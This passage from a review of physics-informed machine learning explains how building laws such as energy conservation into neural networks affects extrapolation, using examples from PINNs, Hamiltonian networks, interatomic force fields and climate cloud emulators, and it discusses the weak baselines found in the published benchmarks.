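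Their remedy, which resembles the pre-training that Chen and colleagues used for options, was to train a network on Burgers' equation with three viscosities, then freeze all but its last layer and train that layer on a fourth. This reduced the error beyond the training window by an average of 82 per cent when pre-training covered times up to 1, and so included the later period, though with other viscosities. When pre-training also stopped at 0.5, which is a stricter test of extrapolation, the reduction was 51 per cent. In both cases the network fitted the training window less well than one trained from scratch. *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions* (2025) used a related method on three equations and reduced the error by 40 per cent on average, partly by retraining on points where the residual was largest.

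Poudel, Kadeethum and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing neural network extrapolation in thermo-fluid systems using steady-state solutions*, use the architecture instead. Many systems settle into a steady state, as coffee settles at room temperature, and engineers can often calculate this state more cheaply than the path towards it. For the coffee, their network would have the form

T(t) = 20 + e^(−0.05t) · g(t),

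where only g comes from the network. The true g is always 70. If the network's g drifted to 100 by two hours, the predicted temperature would be wrong by only 0.07 °C, because the factor in front has almost vanished. Poudel and colleagues report substantially better predictions at later times on problems ranging from a heated rod to three-dimensional heat flow. The steady state has to be right, however. If someone turned the heating off and the room cooled to 15 °C, this network would still bring the coffee to 20 °C.

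New conditions include different starting temperatures as well as later times. A network trained on one cup of coffee gives the solution only for that cup, so a cup that starts at 80 °C needs another network, or one that takes the starting temperature as an input. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to validating AI in physics, accepts that PINNs can in principle extrapolate, but advises researchers to validate every such prediction and give its uncertainty.

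### Comparison with ordinary solvers

When the equation is fully known, it can also be solved without a PINN, by methods that mathematicians have refined for decades. The simplest of these can solve the coffee problem on a calculator. It starts at 90 °C and, for each minute, subtracts 5 per cent of the gap between the coffee and the room. After 60 steps it gives 23.2 °C, while the exact answer is 23.5 °C. Training a network takes thousands of steps, each with many more calculations.

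*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed articles that use machine learning to solve equations related to fluids. Of 82 that compared their speed with a standard method, 76 claimed to be faster. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76, or 79 per cent, had used a weak baseline. Some compared methods at different accuracies. Suppose a network takes 1 second and has an error of 1 per cent, while a standard solver takes 100 seconds and has an error of 0.01 per cent. The network seems 100 times faster, but on a coarser grid the same solver might reach an error of 1 per cent in 0.1 seconds. Others used an inefficient standard method for the comparison.

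They repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method outperformed the network in seven. One network that had seemed 24 times faster turned out to be 10 times slower. Another was still faster, but by a factor of 7 instead of 1,000.

McGreivy and Hakim excluded PINNs from the 76 articles because standard solvers were already known to solve known equations orders of magnitude faster. Instead, they checked a random sample of 60 PINN articles for selective reporting. Only 7 reported speed relative to standard solvers anywhere in the text, and 5 did so in the abstract. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat standard solvers, 61 reported this in the abstract. The difference is consistent with researchers leaving out unfavourable results, although speed may not have been the purpose of some PINN studies. McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings as evidence of reporting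 bias, not proof.

The replies have mostly accepted the criticism. Brandstetter (2024), in *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, agrees that fair comparison has been a problem and calls for harder benchmark problems. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) attributes weak baselines partly to researchers from outside fluid dynamics, who may not know the most efficient numerical methods. Von Bargen and colleagues cite the review as a reason to report running times.

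The problem persists. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) reran one neural solver with its original architectures and obtained errors 2 to 40 times higher than the published ones on every non-trivial case. The original study had not compared the solver with any classical one. When the new study did, the network never made up for its training time, however many problems it solved. Even counting only the network's own calculation, it would have needed to solve about 16 million problems to break even.

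The review by McGreivy and Hakim did not cover the second task, inferring unknown coefficients or missing quantities from measurements. A standard solver needs the coefficients as inputs, so to infer them it has to be combined with a search for the values that fit the data. A PINN solves the equation and searches for the unknowns at the same time, as in the recovery of the pressure around the cylinder. McGreivy and Hakim say that PINNs have had some success with such problems but do not appear to outperform methods that combine a conventional grid with the same kind of search.

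## Pendulums and molecules: energy conservation built into the architecture

A PINN needs the equation of motion in advance, but researchers often know less than that. They may have measurements of a swinging pendulum and know that its total energy stays constant without friction, but have no formula for its motion. A developer can build energy conservation into a network without knowing the formula for the energy. The network outputs a single number, the energy, and its derivatives give the forces or the motion.

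### A ball on a spring

Suppose a ball slides on a frictionless table, and a spring ties it to the centre. At position (x, y) the spring stores an energy of V = (x² + y²)/2, and the force on the ball is the downhill slope of that energy:

force = (−∂V/∂x, −∂V/∂y) = (−x, −y)

The work that the spring does on the ball equals the fall in stored energy between the start and end of the path. If the path ends where it began, that fall is zero, so the total work is zero, just as a hiker who returns to her starting point has climbed exactly as far as she has descended. The argument does not depend on the formula for V. If a smooth network with arbitrary weights replaced V, its forces might be badly wrong, but they still could not create energy around a closed path.

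A network that outputs the two force components directly has no such guarantee. Suppose it learns

force = (−x − 0.01y, −y + 0.01x).

The error is 1 per cent of the true force at every position, and it points at right angles to it. When the ball circles the centre anticlockwise at a distance of 1, the error always pushes it forwards. Over one lap, a distance of 2π, it adds about 0.063 to the ball's energy, which started at 1. The gain compounds, and after 100 laps the ball has more than 500 times its original energy.

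Another network might learn an energy function that makes the spring 1 per cent too stiff, giving a force of (−1.01x, −1.01y). Its error is also 1 per cent everywhere, so a test on held-out positions would give both networks the same score. But with this network the ball only circles slightly too fast and never gains energy. The test measures the size of the errors but not their direction, and here only the direction determines whether the energy error builds up.

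### Learning an energy from observed motion

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, applied this idea to recorded motion. They used a 19th-century form of mechanics that describes a system by its position q and its momentum p, which is mass times velocity. A function H(q, p), the Hamiltonian, gives the total energy, and the motion follows from it:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

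The rate at which H changes along this motion is

(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) + (∂H/∂p)(−∂H/∂q) = 0,

so H stays constant whatever function it is. In a Hamiltonian neural network, the network computes H, and automatic differentiation gives the two rates. Training compares those rates with the observed ones. The unconstrained baseline was a network of the same size that output the two rates directly.

Greydanus and colleagues measured each network's error on individual test points. They also ran each network forward from a test point and compared the energy of the predicted motion with the true energy. The table gives both errors in thousandths, or in millionths for the orbits.

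| System | Test error, ordinary | Test error, Hamiltonian | Energy error, ordinary | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated spring | 37 | 36 | 170 | 0.38 |
| Simulated pendulum | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Real pendulum | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |
| Two bodies in orbit | 30 | 2.8 | 63,000 | 39 |
| Pendulum in images | 17 | 18 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

On the spring, the two networks had almost the same test error, but the ordinary network's energy error was about 450 times larger. Its small errors accumulated as it ran forward. In the orbit test, the ordinary network's path had diverged completely from the true one after a single orbit. The Hamiltonian network's path also drifted, but more slowly, and its energy stayed stable. With three bodies, both networks predicted the motion poorly, although the Hamiltonian network still kept the energy roughly constant.

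The real pendulum had a little friction, so the built-in law of energy conservation did not strictly hold. The Hamiltonian network kept the energy roughly constant when it should have fallen, and its test error was almost three times that of the ordinary network. Its energy error was still much lower than the ordinary network's, probably because the pendulum lost little energy during the short test recording. Greydanus and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and say friction would need a separate model. A system that constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, such as a column of air in a climate model, needs an energy budget that accounts for these exchanges rather than a constant total energy.

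### Removing the ingredients one at a time

A Hamiltonian network contains several assumptions besides energy conservation, which Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) separated in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. They simulated pendulums made of several rigid links or springs, and ran each trained network for 20 times as long as the training trajectories. Their baseline was a neural ODE, a network that outputs rates of change, which a standard solver adds up over time.

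A Hamiltonian network conserves the energy function it learned, which can differ from the true energy. Training matches only the slopes of the function, and small errors in slope can add up. If a slope is wrong by 0.01 in the same direction over a distance of 100, the learned energy is wrong by 1. In tests, the error in the true energy grew steadily with time for both the Hamiltonian networks and the networks they were compared with. Networks that predicted the path equally well violated energy conservation about equally, whichever architecture they had. The Hamiltonian networks predicted paths better overall, so their lower energy error seems to result from the better paths rather than cause them.

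Gruver and colleagues then trained neural ODEs with a penalty for motion that could not come from any Hamiltonian. Even with the best penalty weight, the benefit was negligible.

Most of the Hamiltonian network's advantage over a plain neural ODE came from the simpler assumption that velocity is the rate of change of position. This follows from the usual design, in which H is the sum of kinetic and potential energy, and it means the network only has to learn the acceleration. A plain neural ODE has to learn the relation from data, and any error in it affects every later step. When Gruver and colleagues built the relation into the neural ODE, it matched the Hamiltonian network on many systems, although it did not conserve energy by design.

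The rest of the gain depended on the coordinates. A chain of rigid links is usually described by angles, and in angles the formula for the accelerations has many more terms than the formula for the energy, so the energy is easier to learn. For the springs, described by x and y positions, both formulas are about equally simple, and the Hamiltonian network's advantage disappeared.

Unlike energy conservation, the relation between position and velocity still holds when there is friction. With drag added to the pendulums, the modified neural ODE did nearly as well as a Hamiltonian network with extra terms for drag, using far fewer parameters. Gruver and colleagues also tested the models on simulated robots that have motors and touch the ground, from the physics simulator MuJoCo. On every robot, the Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs, and the modified neural ODE did best. The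 plain neural ODE did best on a magnetic pendulum and a spinning rotor.

Conservation may matter more over longer runs. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) describes five models trained to predict one step of motion under gravity and then run for 2,000 steps. Only the model that conserved a learned energy kept its drift bounded, and its true energy was still wrong by 710 per cent at the end. With a weak soft penalty on energy changes, 123 of 192 runs ended in infinite or undefined numbers. With a penalty 100 times as strong, the drift was small at first but later grew out of control.

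### Forces between atoms

Chemists simulate molecules and materials by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step and repeating this thousands or millions of times. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces, but the time they take grows with the cube of the number of electrons. Networks trained on the results are much faster.

A conservative network outputs the energy of the whole arrangement of atoms and calculates the forces as its derivatives. A direct-force network has a separate output for the forces, which avoids the differentiation step and makes the network two to three times faster. Direct-force networks have also held records for accuracy on large benchmarks. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) suggests that they may fit better because they can adjust energies and forces separately.

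In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) trained the same architecture on liquid water in two ways, either predicting forces directly or deriving them from the network's energy. They also tried training it on direct forces first and then on energy-derived forces.

| Measure | Conservative | Direct | Direct first, then conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force error (meV/Å) | 19.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
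| Energy error (meV per atom) | 0.55 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| Time per atom (milliseconds) | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.071 |

The closed-path law was tested by turning and bending one water molecule, returning it to its starting position and adding up the work done by the predicted forces. The total was zero, apart from rounding error, for the conservative network and 132 meV for the direct one, about five times the typical thermal energy at room temperature.

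The forces can also be checked without following a path. If they come from an energy, moving atom A must have the same effect on the force on atom B as moving B has on the force on A. In the spring example, these effects are −0.01 and +0.01. Bigi and colleagues measure the mismatch as a share of all such effects, which gives 0.01 for the faulty spring. It was 0.004 for their direct network and 0.015 for Orb, a general-purpose direct-force model. Between distant atoms, where the true interaction is weak, the mismatch was about as large as the effect itself. This most affects slow movements involving many molecules, because they depend on these weak interactions.

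### Water that heats itself

Bigi and colleagues then simulated water that exchanged no energy with its surroundings. The conservative network kept the temperature steady. With the direct network, the water warmed by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), and with Orb it warmed about ten times faster. Orb's training data did not include this set of water calculations, which puts it at a disadvantage.

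Simulations often include a thermostat, an artificial correction that holds the temperature near a target, here 300 kelvin. A weak thermostat left the water simulated by the direct network 13 degrees too hot. A strong one restored the target average but slowed the diffusion of the molecules about fivefold, so the simulation took longer to reach new arrangements and lost the speed advantage of direct forces. A thermostat that adjusts all the atoms together disturbed the motion less, but left the oxygen atoms 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4 degrees too cold. Checking only the average temperature would have missed this problem, because the average was correct.

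Direct forces also make it harder to find a stable arrangement of atoms, because following them can lead back to an earlier arrangement. When Bigi and colleagues started from distorted small molecules and applied a strict stopping rule, Orb succeeded in 1 per cent of cases and two conservative general-purpose models succeeded in 92 and 94 per cent. The gap was much smaller for the matched water networks. On liquid water, the direct network succeeded in 52 per cent of cases and the conservative one in 58 per cent.

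### Similar test errors, different materials

Direct-force networks do not always have higher test errors. In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) trained versions of their model eSEN that differed in one design choice at a time. On inorganic materials, the force error was 43.6 with direct forces and 44.0 with forces derived from the energy. On organic molecules, the direct version was clearly worse, at 11.0 against 6.4. The direct version's energy drifted substantially in simulations of both materials and molecules unlike the training data.

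Deriving forces from an energy did not always prevent drift either, because the closed-path guarantee holds only for a smooth energy function. To save time, some networks consider only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours. When one atom moves slightly and another replaces it among those neighbours, the energy jumps, and taking small time steps does not resolve the jump. The version of eSEN with this neighbour limit had nearly the same test error (44.1) but failed to conserve energy.

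The effect on predicted properties was large. The table compares models trained on the same collection of materials. The first score measures how well a model identifies stable materials (1 is perfect). The second is the error in predicted heat conduction, on a scale from 0 to 2. The third is the error in the highest vibration frequency.

| Model | Source of forces | Stable materials | Heat conduction error | Vibration error (kelvin) |
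|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN | Energy | 0.831 | 0.340 | 21 |
| EquiformerV2 | Direct | 0.815 | 1.676 | 280 |
| Orb | Direct | 0.765 | 1.725 | 309 |
| SevenNet | Energy | 0.760 | 0.550 | 26 |

EquiformerV2 identifies stable materials better than SevenNet, but its errors on heat conduction and vibration are much larger. Both properties depend on how forces change when atoms move slightly. Researchers calculate this by moving an atom by 0.01 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and dividing the change in force by the distance. If the force error differs by 0.001 between the two positions, the result is wrong by 0.1. Moving the atom by 0.2 ångström reduces this error to 0.005, although the approximation is cruder. With the larger step, EquiformerV2's vibration error fell from 280 to 58 kelvin.

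Fu and colleagues found that, among models that conserved energy in simulation, low test error was more strongly linked to accurate predictions of properties such as heat conduction. They suggest checking conservation first and then using test error to compare the models that pass.

They also found that direct forces are useful early in training. A network that trained on direct forces for 60 passes through the data, and then on forces derived from the energy for 40, reached a lower validation error in 40 per cent less time than one that used derived forces for all 100. In the water study, the same approach matched the accuracy of a conservative network in about a third of the training time. As with the option prices, the first stage supplies a starting point, but here only the second stage enforces energy conservation.

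Direct forces can also speed up the simulation. Bigi and colleagues used them for most steps and corrected them with conservative forces on every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and the run took about 20 per cent longer than with direct forces alone. Correcting only once every 16 steps made the simulation unstable.

### Whether larger models still need the law

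A direct-force network trained on enough accurate data should come close to conserving energy, because the forces in the data conserve it. Researchers have also asked whether a network can learn the effects of rotation from data. Turning a molecule should leave its energy unchanged and turn the forces with it, and a developer can either build this into the network or train it on rotated copies.

The evidence on building in rotational symmetry is mixed. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained several architectures on up to 34 million molecules. The lead of the networks with built-in symmetry widened as computing power grew, and penalizing other networks for breaking the symmetry did not give the same benefit. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained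 a far larger network, with 730 million parameters and no built-in rotational symmetry. It identified stable materials about as well as eSEN (0.924 against 0.925) and had a lower heat conduction error (0.119 against 0.170). It needed more passes through the data, but each pass took less computation. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as an ongoing debate.

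Energy conservation is harder to learn from examples than rotational symmetry. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues estimate that a network could learn rotational symmetry from about 20,000 orientations of an atom's surroundings, which a large data set can provide. They know of no simple set of extra examples that would teach energy conservation. They trained their largest network on direct forces first, but used forces derived from the energy in the final stage. They report that direct-force models often do worse on practical tasks even when their test errors are equal or better, and recommend them mainly for pre-training or in combination with forces derived from the energy.

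Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 pretrained models, some of them trained on very large data sets. In one test they moved an atom along a bond, compared the predicted force with the slope of the predicted energy, and scored the agreement from 0 to 1. Most models that derive forces from an energy scored above 0.95, and no direct-force model scored above 0.21. The latest version of Orb comes in a direct form, which scored 0.21, and a conservative form, which scored 0.82, although the two share most of their network. The direct models had therefore learned only part of the law, even with more data. Hänseroth and Dreßler still consider direct forces a reasonable choice where speed matters most, as in screening many materials or running very long simulations, particularly if periodic corrections keep the simulation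 stable.

### Conserving the wrong energy

A network can conserve energy exactly and still give the wrong forces. In Hänseroth and Dreßler's tests, the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple textbook formula for the energy between two atoms, scored 0.99 overall. That was higher than any of the 64 networks, but the formula describes real materials poorly.

They also adapted a conservative general-purpose model to one material, molybdenum disulfide with missing sulfur atoms, using 572 quantum-mechanical calculations. Retraining all the weights gave the lowest force error on held-out arrangements, 0.055 eV/Å. Retraining on a mix of the new data and some of the original data gave an error of 0.151 eV/Å. They then simulated a crystal of pure sulfur at 300 kelvin, which was chemically similar to the new training data but not part of it. With the lower-error model, the simulated crystal heated to nearly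 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps, and the simulation broke down at step 140. The simulation with the higher-error model completed all 10,000 steps.

Both models derived their forces from an energy, so both conserved energy. Retraining on a narrow dataset had distorted the first model's energy function for arrangements of atoms outside that dataset. The held-out arrangements came from the same material as the training data.

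## Clouds in a warmer climate: conserving energy and choosing the right inputs

Climate scientists also want networks that conserve energy, as the networks for atomic forces do. But they want to use these networks in a climate warmer than any on record, so the networks have to work outside the range of past observations.

### Why climate models need a stand-in for clouds

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns, typically 50 to 100 kilometres wide, and calculates how air, heat and water move between them. Clouds can be a few hundred metres across, too small for this grid, but they carry heat and moisture upwards, reflect sunlight and produce rain. Modellers therefore add a parameterisation, a set of formulas that estimates the combined effect of a column's clouds from its average temperature, humidity and wind. Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) explain in *Deep learning to represent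 sub-grid processes in climate models* that these hand-made formulas produce persistent errors, such as too much drizzle and too few heavy downpours. The formulas also cause much of the uncertainty about how far the Earth will warm.

Models with grid cells of 4 kilometres or less can simulate storm clouds directly, but they are too slow for long climate projections. To produce training data, Rasp and colleagues simulated an ocean-covered planet with a small model of this kind running inside every column of the atmosphere. One simulated year gave about 140 million examples. Each example paired 94 numbers describing a column, such as its temperature and humidity at 30 heights, with 65 numbers describing how clouds and radiation changed it, such as how fast they warmed and moistened the air at each height.

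With the trained network in place of the cloud model, the whole climate model ran ten times faster, stayed stable, and reproduced the heavy rain and tropical waves of the slower version. But when Rasp and colleagues warmed the sea by 4 kelvin, the network blurred the tropical rain belt and produced unrealistic heating near the surface. A network trained only on the warmer climate worked near the equator in the original climate but failed at the poles, which were colder than anything in its training data. A third network, trained on half a year of each climate, did well in both and at the temperatures in between.

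Rasp and colleagues' network conserved energy approximately, even though they had not built conservation into it, and the planet's total energy did not drift over 50 simulated years. Approximate conservation may not be enough for a climate projection. Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019) point out in *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling* that carbon dioxide changes the energy balance by only around 1 watt per square metre in realistic simulations, so errors of that size can hide its effect. A false gain of 1 watt per square metre would warm the whole column of air by about 3 kelvin in a year if nothing offset it.

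### Closing a budget with a penalty or a final layer

Beucler and colleagues wanted their network to obey four laws in every column: conservation of energy, water, sunlight and infrared radiation. They tried a soft constraint and a hard one. The soft constraint uses the loss

L = α · (average squared gap in the budgets) + (1 − α) · (average squared error),

where α sets the weight on the laws. The hard constraint leaves the loss alone and adds fixed layers at the end of the network, which calculate some of the outputs from the others.

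An energy budget with two outputs shows how these layers work. Suppose 300 watts per square metre of sunlight enter a column and none leaves. The air absorbs an amount A and the surface absorbs an amount G, so A + G must equal 300. The true values are A = 70 and G = 230. An ordinary network predicts A and G separately. A network with a hard constraint predicts only A, and its final layer sets G = 300 − A.

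| Network | Air, A | Surface, G | Gap in the budget | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 70 | 230 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 75 | 235 | +10 | 25 |
| Final layer, good estimate of A | 75 | 225 | 0 | 25 |
| Final layer, poor estimate of A | 150 | 150 | 0 | 6,400 |

The soft constraint would add a penalty of 10² = 100 to the ordinary network's loss, before weighting. The final layer closes the budget for any A, including a very bad one. If the errors in the two outputs are a and g, then

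(a + g)² = a² + g² + 2ag.

The left side is the squared gap in the budget. Setting it to zero makes the errors cancel but does not make either of them small.

The real network had 218 outputs. Ordinary layers produced 214 of them, and four fixed layers calculated the rest in sequence: the sunlight that the surface absorbs, the infrared radiation it loses, and then the moistening and warming of the lowest layer of air. The two radiation values come first because they are used to calculate the energy budget.

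Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2021) tested this design further in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*. On the familiar climate, the average squared error was 149 (W/m²)² for the unconstrained network, 151 with a weak penalty and 152 with the final layers. The hard constraint therefore made the network slightly less accurate overall. As the two-output example would suggest, it improved the prediction of the combined heating and moistening of the column, which appears in the energy budget, but not of the separate parts.

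The calculated outputs had larger errors than if the network had predicted them directly. An output that closes a budget combines the errors of all the others, so if two direct outputs are too high by 5 and 3, the calculated one is too low by 8. Beucler and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the calculated outputs about twice the weight in the loss, which somewhat increased the overall error. They also tried closing the budgets only after training. Overall accuracy was within 3 per cent of the built-in version, but the errors in the calculated outputs were usually much larger because the network had never trained on them.

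### Two papers that seem to disagree

Beucler and colleagues (2019) conclude that all the constraints help a network generalise to a warmer climate. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Physically-Consistent, Data-Driven Models of Convection*, conclude that constraints are "insufficient to guarantee generalizability". In both papers, networks trained on the ocean planet were tested on a version whose sea surface was 4 kelvin warmer. The table gives the 2019 results, where the typical gap is the square root of the average squared gap in the budgets, in watts per square metre.

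| Model | Squared error, familiar climate | Squared error, 4 K warmer | Typical gap, familiar climate | Typical gap, 4 K warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 295 | 747 | 5 | 16 |
| Unconstrained network | 156 | 633 | 21 | about 550 |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.01) | 154 | 471 | 11 | about 45 |
| Strong penalty (α = 0.5) | 177 | 496 | 2 | 22 |
| Final layers | 169 | 567 | 0 | 0 |

In the warmer climate, every constrained network had an error 10 to 26 per cent lower than the unconstrained one, which supports the 2019 conclusion. But the lowest error there was still three times as large as in the familiar climate. The gain did not depend on how closely a network satisfied the laws. The final layers closed the budgets exactly and helped least, while the weak penalty left large gaps in them and helped most. Beucler and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so some of these differences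 may be due to chance.

The 2020 paper looked at the tropics, where the test is hardest. When the whole sea warms by 4 kelvin, temperate water becomes as warm as water nearer the equator used to be, and such temperatures are already in the network's training data. Only the tropical sea becomes warmer than anything in that data, so a global average mixes familiar conditions with new ones. In the warmer tropics, the unconstrained network, the penalised one and the one with final layers all made very large errors, such as overestimating fivefold how much clouds moisten the air. The final layers could still balance the water budget, because too much moistening at one height can be offset by too little at another, or by too little rain.

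The two results are compatible because enforcing conservation reduced the average error somewhat but gave the networks no information about how clouds behave in warmer air. The review *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for ocean models, and adds that physical constraints sometimes make performance or stability worse.

Common tests can miss this weakness. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) notes that ClimSim, a widely used benchmark for cloud networks, covers ten simulated years of one steady climate, with eight years for training and validation and two for testing. The paper suggests that an unfamiliar season can stand in for a warmer climate when warming changes the inputs strongly enough.

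### Inputs that stay familiar as the climate warms

The 2020 paper's remedy was to change the network's inputs. Cloud networks usually take in specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in each kilogram of air. The maximum amount of vapour that air can hold rises almost exponentially with temperature. Near sea level it is about 22 grams per kilogram at 27 °C and 28 grams at 31 °C.

Suppose the warmest air in the training data is at 27 °C, so no example contains much more than 22 grams of vapour per kilogram of air. If the climate warms by 4 kelvin, that air contains 22.5 grams when it is 80 per cent saturated, which is outside the training range. Its relative humidity, the amount of vapour divided by the maximum at that temperature, is 80 per cent, which is common in the training data. A network that uses relative humidity as its input is therefore given a value within its training range.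 This input also builds in a known law, the Clausius-Clapeyron relation, which gives how much the maximum rises with temperature as well as the fact that it rises.

Beucler and colleagues also rescaled the outputs, dividing the heating and moistening by the typical amount of heat and moisture that a surface at that temperature adds to the air. Both changes reduced the errors in the warmer tropics. Some errors remained because storm clouds reach higher in a warmer climate.

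Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, which a journal published in 2024, left the outputs alone and rescaled three inputs:

- Relative humidity replaces specific humidity.
- Plume buoyancy replaces temperature. It measures how strongly air from near the surface would float at each height if it rose without mixing with its surroundings.
- A wind-like quantity replaces the latent heat flux, the energy that evaporation carries into the air. Evaporation depends on the wind and on how much more vapour the air near the surface could hold, and the second factor increases with warming. Dividing by it leaves a number that depends mainly on the wind.

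They trained networks on an ocean planet 4 kelvin colder than the reference climate and tested them on one 4 kelvin warmer. They chose the rescalings using a test on the reference climate, so the warmest simulation did not influence the choice. They also tested the networks on a similarly cold planet with continents and seasons. The table gives average squared errors.

| Model trained on the cold ocean planet | Same climate | 8 K warmer | Planet with continents |
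|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula, raw inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, rescaled inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Network, rescaled inputs and dropout | 198 | 483 | 224 |

The rescaling made almost no difference in the training climate, so an ordinary test would not have shown its benefit. In the warmer climate it cut the error by four fifths. The network with raw inputs had nearly three times the error of the linear formula there, although it had been much more accurate in the training climate. In the warmer tropics, changing the humidity input to relative humidity was enough to reduce the error by a factor of five to ten. With all three changes, the error was within about 25 per cent of that of a network trained directly on the warm climate.

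On the planet with continents, the network with rescaled inputs did worse than the linear formula until Beucler and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and a layer that standardises the inputs. When they trained on the warm ocean planet, rescaling only reduced the error on the planet with continents from 1,354 to 1,241, while the linear formula's error was 507. One reason may be that the evaporation rescaling works less well over land, where evaporation does not increase with temperature in the same way.

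Even networks trained on both the cold and warm planets did better with the rescaled inputs in about 95 per cent of comparisons.

### Tests by other teams

*CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) compares the rescaled inputs with inputs that a neural network learns. O'Gorman had also worked on the rescaled inputs, and the simulations came from the same source. During training, the network receives temperature and humidity from the present climate and a warmer one, but the effects of clouds only from the present one. An extra term in the loss trains it to convert the temperature and humidity into internal quantities that have the same distribution in both climates.

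In the original climate, the share of variation explained was 0.72 with raw inputs, 0.72 with relative humidity and buoyancy, and 0.75 with the learned inputs. With 4 kelvin of warming, these fell to 0.26, 0.46 and 0.53. The learned inputs were more accurate, but relative humidity and buoyancy gave more consistent results across training runs. The method needs future temperatures and humidities, which have to come from another model.

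These tests compared the networks' predictions with stored data. In a running climate model, each prediction changes the weather that the next one depends on. Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, ran networks inside a global atmosphere model at Météo-France, the French weather service. Storm clouds were active in only about 10 per cent of columns, but an earlier network produced weak storm activity in the others, which led to too much high cloud. The team added a second network that predicts whether a column has storm clouds.

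The version that left this second network switched off had the lowest error on stored data. Inside the running model, its errors in high cloud were at least as large as those of the earlier network, while the version with the switch greatly reduced them. Germain and colleagues also confirmed that replacing specific humidity with relative humidity improved simulations of a warmer climate. This evidence is useful because the network interacted with the rest of the model throughout.

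### Separating warm seas from carbon dioxide

Some newer networks replace the whole atmosphere model instead of only the clouds. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes an emulator that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to predict the next six hours. It can simulate about 1,500 years in a day. It conserves the total mass of dry air and moisture exactly, and it accurately reproduced the temperature trends of the past 80 years.

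But when researchers warmed the sea surface everywhere by 4 kelvin and left carbon dioxide unchanged, the version of the neural network trained on SHiELD, a physics-based model, predicted that the land would cool, whereas in SHiELD itself the land warmed. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) traces this wrong-sign effect to the training data, in which sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide rose together, much as price and season changed together in the two-season shop.

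A network can fit such data well by giving sea temperature a negative effect and carbon dioxide too large a positive one, but it will predict cooling when only the sea warms. Clark and colleagues found a milder form of this error when they ran the emulator from 1979 with observed sea temperatures but kept carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. The emulator predicted only about 0.3 kelvin of near-surface air warming between 1980 and 2020, because it had attributed too much of the past trend to carbon dioxide.

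An emulator trained on steady climates with one, two and four times the recent level of carbon dioxide had a related fault. If carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples, the ocean takes years to warm, which slows the warming of the air above it. This emulator, which ran with a simplified ocean, shifted the atmosphere almost immediately to the state it would eventually reach, with the lower atmosphere taking about 90 days.

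### Random carbon dioxide and an energy constraint

Clark and colleagues ran the physics-based model under conditions not found in the historical record. In nine five-year simulations, the sea surface warmed by 1 kelvin a year. Every 30 days they drew a new carbon dioxide level at random, from a quarter to four times a central value that was one, two or four times the recent level. The sea temperature therefore no longer indicated the carbon dioxide level.

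They then trained emulators with and without these data, and with and without a constraint on the planet's total energy, using two sets of starting weights for each of the four combinations. Every emulator trained on 90 simulated years, so the ones with the random data did not have more data in total. All the emulators conserved dry air and moisture.

After each six-hour step, the energy constraint compares the change in the atmosphere's energy with the energy that entered through the top and bottom, then adds the same small amount to the temperature everywhere so that the two match. The physics-based model gains about 1.13 watts per square metre that its own energy budget does not account for. Clark and colleagues included this amount in the constraint because strict conservation does not hold in these data.

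| Test | Effect of the random carbon dioxide data | Effect of the energy constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Sea 4 K warmer, carbon dioxide unchanged | Needed for an accurate response | No consistent difference |
| Carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled | Needed for the right speed of response | Slowed the overly fast response without the random data, but not enough; not critical with them |

When the sea was 4 kelvin warmer, the emulator with both the random data and the constraint produced a pattern of warming that differed from the physics-based model's by only 0.22 kelvin (root mean square). After a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, the emulators with random data followed the physics-based model closely in both the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, and even the one without the constraint approximately conserved energy. The emulator with the constraint but no random data had not reached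 the right climate after ten years.

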